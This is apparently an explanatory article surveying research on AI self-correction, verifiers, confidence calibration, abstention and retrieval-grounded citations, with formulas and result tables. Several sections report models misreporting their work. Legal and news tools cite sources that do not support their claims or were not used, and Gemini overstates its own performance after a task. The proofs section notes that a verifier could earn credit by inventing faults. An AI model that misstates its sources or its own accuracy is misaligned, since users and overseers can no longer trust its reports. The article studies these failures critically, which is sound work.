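Asking for a replacement without reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same reason as the first, compared with 75% expected by chance. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, with the incorrect justification that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it chose the same puzzle and gave the same justification.

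Weatherhead and colleagues report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models, but the average gain across the paper's scores for individual models is about 22 points in both groups. The results also don't show that models can correct themselves unaided, because the judges told them which questions had failed. Reflection couldn't lower the score, because the models never revised a valid question.

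### Correcting a step before answering

A model can also catch a mistake before it states an answer. Suppose it writes that 17 × 6 is 92, corrects this to 102 two lines later, and then solves the problem. Kang and colleagues would count this as a right first answer with no correction. Small gains from checks made after the first answer therefore don't show that reasoning models never correct earlier steps. Some of the improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning may come from corrections like this one.

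Chen, Wu and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1. In a geometry problem, part of a triangle had an area of 288, but the model had used coordinates from the accompanying diagram, which gave the whole triangle an area of only 81. The model detected the contradiction, traced it to coordinates meant only for drawing the diagram, and started again. Such a full diagnosis was rare, and the model often restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

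Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured the effect of corrections made during reasoning. They cut a small reasoning model's solutions at various points, had the model continue from each cut, and compared how often it reached the right answer from cuts before and after a correction. Most corrections made little difference, some made success less likely, and a few made it much more likely. They measured this only in solutions that ended with the right answer, which probably makes corrections look more helpful than they usually are.

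Reasoning before answering can also prevent mistakes. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested eleven models on seven kinds of medical task. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Doctors who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

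The paper concludes that written reasoning lets models check their own answers and detect errors. That may be true, but the comparison shows only that answers were better with reasoning than without it. Working through a case may instead have kept the model from making a mistake, as it did for GPT-4 in Nagel's pizza problem.

Reasoning before answering helps on many medical tasks, but some studies are less favourable. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), reasoning models hallucinated in 68.7% of cases and other models in 64.7%, and reasoning sometimes carried an early false premise through to the conclusion. The study compared different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the 4-point gap. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) links failures to longer chains of reasoning and a weaker connection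 to clinical concepts.

### Early mistakes and late ones

Wolf and colleagues also offer a theory of when reflection helps a model search for a solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with two options, and only one route is right. A model choosing at random would find it about once in a million attempts. Learning that an attempt failed, or that its last step was wrong, rules out just one route, while learning that its first step was wrong rules out half of them.

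In the theory, a model makes an attempt, identifies a step that seems wrong and becomes less likely to take that step again. How much less likely should depend on how good it is at finding mistakes. Suppose that it picks out the first wrong step with probability r and otherwise blames the last right one. Each time it flags a step, it should divide the odds of taking that step again by

r ÷ (1 − r)

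If r is 80%, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. If r is 50%, the odds don't change, because the model's judgement is no better than chance.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options at each step. Without reflection, the number of attempts can double with every extra step. They also prove that finding only late mistakes may not help. If the model must first eliminate every mistake in the second half of a solution, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for at least 2^(n/2) attempts, where n is the number of steps. That is 1,024 attempts for 20 steps and more than a million for 40.

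The theory suggests one reason why checking an answer afterwards achieves so little. A check that only repeats the last part of the working won't find an early mistake. The theory also helps to explain why the models Tyen and colleagues tested did so much better once they were given the location of their mistakes.

It is harder to say how often real models meet the theory's conditions. When Wolf and colleagues planted mistakes in simple arithmetic and equations, a small model often found the exact step with the mistake, though it sometimes picked a later one, and real problems are harder than these. The theory also assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has ruled out, but they found that real models do return to such steps, and that the resulting loops account for many of their failures.

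### Training a model to judge its own answers

If models are bad at finding their mistakes, one remedy is to train them to do it. Chen, Wang and colleagues rewarded models only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. A program labelled each solution by comparing its answer with the known one. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

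They compared this with ordinary training on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six mathematics tests and how often they correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained only to judge | Solving, alternating both | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained only to judge |
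|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they used much less text. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to solve.

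Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved by 4.4 points at judging when trained only to solve, nearly as much as when trained to judge. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for models larger than those they tested.

They also tested correction during reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the models continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to solve. This is better evidence of self-correction than higher accuracy alone, because each partial solution already contained a mistake. But like Tsui's benchmark, the test included no correct partial solutions, so it couldn't measure how often the model would abandon correct reasoning.

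### Training a model to explain what is wrong

A label can teach a model that a solution is wrong without teaching it where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by using two copies of the same model. Both see a problem and an attempted solution, but one copy, the teacher, also sees a correct reference solution:

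teacher: P(verdict and comments | problem, attempt, reference solution)

student: P(verdict and comments | problem, attempt)

The teacher has an easier task because it can compare the two solutions. Training makes the student's verdicts and comments more like the teacher's and rewards correct verdicts. Once trained, the student works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested a trained verifier on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. The model wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or commented on it, and the model used any comments to revise it, for up to 20 rounds. On the hard problems, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% when the verifier had no special training. On the hardest problems, which the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, roughly double the result with the untrained verifier.

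The gains were larger on science questions, for which they trained a separate verifier. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, scored 8.0% without a verifier.

The improvement came from better comments as well as better verdicts. In one experiment, the researchers told the model truthfully whether each solution was right and varied only the comments. On hard problems, an untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points more than a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. Stechly and colleagues had found that explanations made little difference, but they used an older model and different puzzles.

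Wu and Raghunathan also compared revising a solution with writing new ones and letting the verifier choose among them, using the same number of attempts. Revision worked better for the original model, but not for one trained further only on final answers, which had become better at first attempts without learning to use comments. After they trained that model further with the verifier's comments included, its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, before any comments, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. More training on final answers alone had no such effect. So training a model to use corrections can also improve its first answers, as training on long reflections did for Kang and colleagues.

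### Checking proofs

A proof can't be checked by comparing final answers, because the problem already states the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to judge them. Its verifier looks for faults in a proof, and a second check, called meta-verification, assesses whether those faults are real. Without this second check, the verifier could earn credit for rejecting a bad proof even if it had invented the faults.

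The model's training rewards it for examining its own proof and fixing problems before it submits a final version. As its proofs improve, they become harder to judge. The developers therefore run more verification on these proofs to label them automatically, and use the labels to improve the verifier. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan tried something similar to meta-verification, using GPT-5.2 for the second check, and found little benefit. But they didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so their result is weak evidence of how well the original works.

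### Has the outside information gone?

These trained verifiers need no answer key when a user asks a question, so a model that uses one to check its own work is, in that sense, correcting itself without outside input. But each verifier learned to check from information its trainers supplied. Chen, Wang and colleagues used known answers, while Wu and Raghunathan used known answers and complete reference solutions. According to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on human ratings of the verifier's comments.

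Wu and Raghunathan also trained the model without reference solutions, letting it comment on its own work instead of using a specially trained verifier. Across both sets of problems, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained verifier's help. After 20 rounds of revision, it scored 39.4% without the verifier and 43.3% with it. Reference solutions therefore helped but weren't essential. The reward still depended on known answers, however, so even this version had outside information about which solutions were right.

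Moving the information into training is still useful, because a trained verifier can apply what it has learned to new problems of the same kind. In the same way, a child who learns arithmetic from a teacher can later check a bill alone, even one the teacher never saw. How far this carries over to other kinds of problem is less clear. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan trained separate verifiers for mathematics and science, and list computer code and open-ended reasoning among the areas they have yet to try.

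DeepSeek's automatic labelling relies least on new outside information, since the verifier helps produce its own training data. But if the verifier repeatedly misses the same fault, running it more often may only add apparent support for the same wrong label. In *Mind the Gap*, models trained on their own filtered answers stopped improving after two or three rounds, which suggests that such a process may need new information from time to time.

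## Does a model carry an inner sign that it is wrong?

A trained verifier judges an answer that a model has already written. If the model held some trace of its own uncertainty, the model or an outside program could use it to decide whether to trust an answer, which would take fewer resources than a verifier. Researchers have looked for this trace in the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, the agreement among repeated answers, and the numbers inside the network.

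### Four signals

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its probability is 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 here. A variant called P(True) shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. If z is the model's raw score for the token "True" minus its raw score for "False", then

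P(True) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Stated confidence is simpler to get. A user can ask any chatbot how sure it is, and the chatbot writes a number. But that number is also generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

Agreement among repeated answers deals with a weakness of token probabilities, which is that a model may be sure of a fact but unsure how to word it. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and says "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In its simplest form, with p for the share of answers in each group,

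semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p)

The shares here are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. Five different answers given twice each would have an entropy of 2.32 bits.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether its answer will be right. These activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Training a probe requires access to them and a set of answers that someone has already marked, so it relies on outside information, as training the verifiers did.

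### Calibrated but useless, or useful but uncalibrated

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get five right. One is 50% confident every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The other is 95% confident in each right answer and 85% confident in each wrong one. Its confidence is far too high overall, but anyone who knew the pattern could reject every answer below 90% and keep only the right ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also points out that confidence can separate right from wrong answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

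Each property has its own measure. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0 for the first model. For the second it is

0.5 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.85 − 0| = 0.45

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second model's is 1.

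Of the two faults, poor calibration is much easier to fix. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues took P(True) scores from Qwen3-14B, an open model. They used 500 marked answers to fit two numbers, α and β, and replaced z with αz + β. On trivia questions, this improved the Brier score, the measure used in forecasting tournaments, from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779, because stretching and shifting the scores doesn't change their order.

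### What agreement misses

Early results were encouraging. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that models gave well-calibrated scores on various kinds of multiple-choice question. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* called semantic entropy for detecting arbitrary errors, where a model without the relevant knowledge gives different answers to the same question.

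Such checks can miss consistent errors, as Terven and colleagues note. If a model says in all ten attempts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had said Canberra every time. Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is, and a misconception common in the training text can be very stable.

When Kalai and colleagues tested the two-answer precaution on GPT-5, about a third of the model's wrong answers passed, along with 86% of its right ones. Agreement therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.7. That is useful evidence, but one in four of the answers that passed was still wrong.

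### Stated confidence in newer models

On US medical exam questions, models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave confidence scores above 80%, whether their answers were right or wrong. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the models' token probabilities were also high, but more often for right answers than for wrong ones. The token probabilities therefore held some information about correctness that was mostly missing from the stated scores.

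*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were 88% confident on average and 79% accurate. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Confidence that follows difficulty only loosely is enough to produce this pattern, because it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier.

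To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to say how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. Official life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the five reasoning models were 53.5% confident and 54.2% accurate, while the other six were 66.5% confident and 52.8% accurate. Reasoning may help here because a model can work through mortality rates before naming a number. But the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which long reasoning made models better at the task and worse at judging their own answers.

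A model's confidence might also reflect how hard a question is in general, with no information about that model in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer various questions. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that when one model answered yes and another no, the one that answered yes was hardly more likely to do better. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was difficult and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

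This could explain why GPT-5-mini abstained on the questions it was likely to get wrong. It may have recognised that the questions were obscure rather than detected gaps in its own memory. A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care about the difference. The study also used yes-or-no judgements that models made without attempting the question. It set aside the success of reasoning models on mathematics because they worked out the problem when asked about their confidence, though in practice that is a good way for a model to find out whether it can solve the problem.

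On three of the six tests, a simple statistical classifier predicted success better than the model's own verdict did. The classifier used only surface features of the text the model wrote while assessing itself, so that text contained relevant information that the verdict didn't reflect.

### People and chatbots after the test

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks were predicting American football results and Oscar winners, naming what quick sketches depicted, and answering two sets of trivia questions. For the sketches and trivia, participants estimated their total score before and after the main round, without learning which answers were right. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true scores each time.

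| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 2.95 → 2.36 | 1.47 → 3.67 | 9.10 → 13.47 | not tested | not tested |
| 22 general trivia questions | 3.51 → 3.72 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 2.15 → 1.44 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| 30 questions about a university | 4.84 → 4.28 | 6.39 → 6.62 | 1.57 → 3.58 | 1.08 → 1.50 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The contrast was starkest on the sketches. Gemini predicted it would recognise 10 out of 20, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. The university's announcement, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. In the full results, however, Haiku's estimates improved on both sets of trivia and Sonnet's on one, while people's estimates improved clearly only on the sketches. On general trivia,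 people became less confident but no more accurate about their own performance. They lowered their estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, although they had got 11.5 right and tossing a coin would have got 11.

Not everyone started out overconfident. People estimated their scores about right before the general trivia, and Sonnet underestimated its scores on both trivia sets. The prediction tasks can't show whether participants adjusted their estimates, because they estimated their totals only after making their predictions. On individual trivia questions, people's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the general set was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet.

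Cash and colleagues suggest that people, unlike models, can draw on how a task felt, such as a struggle to remember. That fits the sketches, but Haiku's results are an exception. The models are also old by now, since the study ran from November 2023 to March 2025 and used those that were free at the time, from ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A later study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no people for comparison. Each model received nine offers of programming work in a row. It could decline, or accept and gain a dollar for success or lose one for failure, and it learned the result of each job it took. The researchers chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Every model remained overconfident after nine offers. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5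 still earned much more as they went along, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs. They didn't become much better at telling which jobs they could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

On longer programming tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. So some newer models adjust when told they have failed, but just working on the task often doesn't correct them.

### Committing or abstaining

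Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for the point at which a model settles on answering. They used questions with no known answer and questions whose supporting text lacked the necessary information, mixed with answerable ones. Before the model wrote anything, they calculated

margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

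A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched the model's actual behaviour 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but it was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

To find which parts of the network produce the margin, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a part that carries information between tokens) and on each of the layers' other processing blocks. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure to open every gate and then to close them all. Only the gates that mattered to the margin did not give way to this pressure, and in a typical model they belonged to about 5% of the components. The components that promote answering tended to come earlier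 in the network than those that promote abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are a failure of control, not of knowledge. The figures only partly support this. The models answered 30% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused 32% of the answerable ones, so they were not simply too eager to answer. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions to 20% but raised refusals of answerable ones to 42%. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, so those components can't simply promote answering.

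A small classifier given these components separately did better than the margin, raising the accuracy of the decision from 69% to 81%. Needless refusals fell from 32% to 13%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the figures imply, unwarranted answers fell only from 30% to about 25%. The network therefore contained information that was not used in its own decision, but most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on the same task. One likely reason is that a model can be equally consistent whether it answers correctly, repeats an unfounded answer or declines every time.

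The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. A probe that detects missing information in a passage may not detect a fact the model recalls incorrectly.

### Learning to hold back

Terven and colleagues tried two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. The first was reinforcement learning, with rewards that penalised errors. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. The system showed an answer only if the predicted probability that it was right exceeded a set threshold. The table gives results per 100 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

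| Method | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Filtering by recalibrated P(True) | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Filtering by the trained selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

The selector let through ten more right answers than P(True) with about the same number of wrong ones. This improved the trade-off between right and wrong answers, which recalibration alone can't do. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 43% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, and abstaining every time would have scored higher. In a selected sample of 150 responses, a reviewer also found 40 that the automatic marker had wrongly counted as errors, though correcting them hardly changed the comparison on trivia.

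The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive, perhaps partly because the training compares each attempt with others at the same question. If the model answers every time, the penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

Prompting takes even fewer resources. *I-CALM* asks the model for its confidence, states payoffs, and gives it principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. To measure how many correct answers were lost to abstention, the researchers made models guess on the questions they had declined to answer. The table compares the method with simply telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, on questions that include many obscure facts.

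| Model | "I don't know" prompt: errors withheld | "I don't know" prompt: right answers kept | *I-CALM*: errors withheld | *I-CALM*: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.7% | 46.8% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.0% | 83.6% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 0.6% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

The simple prompt made Llama refuse almost everything, but for GPT-5-mini the choice between methods is closer. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones with the simple prompt, and 36 right and 20 wrong with the fuller method. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two methods are about equal. If errors do more harm, as they do in a court filing, the simple prompt is better.

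Models also follow stated payoffs only loosely. When the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, GPT-5-mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. It withheld 47% of the answers it would have got wrong, almost the same share as with the 1-point penalty.

### Can a model explain its mistake?

A model that has made a mistake will usually explain it if asked. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models that give such explanations also judge well. Six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much older GPT-4o, read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

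DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. Yet when given the texts without any background, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%. A model that makes more mistakes has more to criticise, so comparing it with more accurate models is not quite fair. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate, at 25%, but mentioned stereotypes in only two of 114 explanations. How often a model mentions stereotypes evidently depends on something other than how often it is wrong.

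DeepSeek's explanation may still have been true. Lee chose texts that contradict stereotypes about age, so anyone who saw the answers could have given the same explanation without knowing what happened inside the model. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise gave reasons that an outsider might have guessed. Each session also started from scratch, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply what it had said.

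The study used three texts on a single topic, counted word stems instead of judging what the explanations meant, and had no human participants for comparison. Stated confidence rose slightly with accuracy only for Claude Fable 5, and three models stated higher confidence when they were wrong. With just three texts, one misleading passage could produce that pattern, so it is weak evidence of how these models behave elsewhere.

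### From a warning to an answer

A warning that an answer is wrong rarely reveals the right one, as DeepSeek's choices for the boy's text show. Over 42 sessions it chose the 28-year-old woman 25 times, the 45-year-old man 13 times and the boy 4 times. The entropy of those choices is 1.29 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, so the disagreement was a good reason for doubt. But a majority vote would have picked the woman, although the right answer was the boy, whom DeepSeek chose least often.

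Passing a doubtful question to the model that reports the highest confidence is unlikely to help much either, if Moran and Whiting are right that reported confidence mostly reflects a sense of difficulty that models share. Searching for evidence is more promising, and a confidence signal can be used to choose when to search. With *I-CALM*, GPT-5-mini withheld 44 of every 100 answers, 35 of which would have been wrong. Searching only for those 44 would give the system a chance to correct 35 errors, but 20 other errors would go out unchecked.

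## Does tying answers to sources make them true?

Searching for evidence would improve GPT-5-mini's doubtful answers only if the search found the right documents and the model interpreted them correctly. Tests of legal, news and medical tools show that both steps often fail. Newer tools seldom invent sources, but they still cite the wrong ones and present outdated facts as current.

### From question to citation

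Most tools that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose someone asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The tool turns the question into a query, either keywords or a vector that represents its meaning, and fetches the best-matching passages from a database. It adds them to the model's input along with the question, the model writes an answer, and the tool shows citations. The date, 1954, is now in the input, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training for it. That makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

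Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools for lawyers and found failures at each stage. The search can fetch the wrong passage. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real opinion by someone else, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. A passage can also be out of date. The same tool explained abortion law using a real opinion that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

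The model can also misread a good passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. A model can also make claims its sources don't support, as when the same tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

A tool may also write a sentence first and look for a citation afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did this, because it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. If the tool was omitting citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law, readers lost the citations that would have warned them the rule might no longer hold.

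### True, supported and derived

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, as *Obergefell v. Hodges* held. If that claim instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded and count it as a hallucination. A claim can also be false even if its citation supports it, because the source may be wrong or outdated.

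A claim is derived from a source if the model made it because of what the source says. This is harder to establish, since a model may recall an answer from training and then attach a source that happens to agree. One could test this by changing the date in the *Brown* passage to 1955. A model that still answered 1954 would be right, but it wouldn't have taken the date from the passage. Whether a single answer was derived from its source hardly matters if the answer is true and supported, but it does matter when facts change, because a model that ignores its sources will keep giving the old answer.

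Even a claim derived from accurate figures can be false. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an example found by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July from the 14,526 who had arrived through August 1. The arithmetic was right, but the result, 12,210, included the arrivals on August 1.

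By the odds formula, a citation is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims get citations more often than false ones do. If a tool attaches a link to every sentence, the factor is 1, so a link doesn't change the odds that a sentence is true until somebody opens it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown* in reply to every question.

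### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They put the questions to the tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was true and its citations supported it, as incomplete if the tool refused or cited nothing for its main claims, and as a hallucination if it was false or misgrounded. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

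| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without access to documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it left questions unanswered. When it or Westlaw's tool did answer, the answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

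Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer failed if it contained a single false statement. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 96% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is about one in three (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

These figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. But the tools were most accurate on the 22 questions that contained a mistaken premise, and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers ask in practice, so trick questions don't explain the errors. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can misreport its sources even when it has access to the right ones.

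### When the passages fall short

The companies publish little about how their tools work, so Magesh and colleagues could often only guess which step had failed. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated failures of search from failures of reading. If Q is the question and C the retrieved passages, then

C is sufficient for Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C

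Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the right answer, and a sufficient passage can lead a model to a false one.

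Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the passages as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question, after checking that it agreed with people on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On Musique, a test whose questions require combining several facts, 55% of the questions came with insufficient passages.

Large models such as GPT-4o did well when the passages contained enough information to answer the question. When they didn't, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. A model that would have said "I don't know" without any passages may therefore give a wrong answer after reading some on the right subject, perhaps because the passages contain a plausible name or date.

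But models also gave right answers with insufficient passages, between 35% and 62% of the time. Some of these answers probably came from memory, and others from combining memory with a partial clue. If s is the share of questions with sufficient passages, a the accuracy on those questions and b the accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the retrieved passages are sufficient for 45% of questions, and the model answers 85% of those questions correctly and 40% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then about 60%. Perfect retrieval would raise it to 85%, and the remaining errors would come from the model rather than from retrieval. Abstaining whenever the passages were insufficient would prevent 33 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lose 22 right ones.

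Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence when deciding whether to show an answer. This raised the proportion of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the answers shown. Training a smaller model, Mistral 3, to abstain worked less well, because the model also gave fewer right answers.

### News answers in 2025

In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and graded 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

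That total includes more than false answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, problems with sourcing 31%, and missing context 14%. Gemini also raised the total considerably, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three.

Most of Gemini's problems were with sources, and the wording of the questions may have contributed. The journalists told each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. The graders were well placed to notice such misattributions, but they were also judging how the assistants treated the graders' own employers.

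Many citations were to sources that the answers did not use, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The others included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

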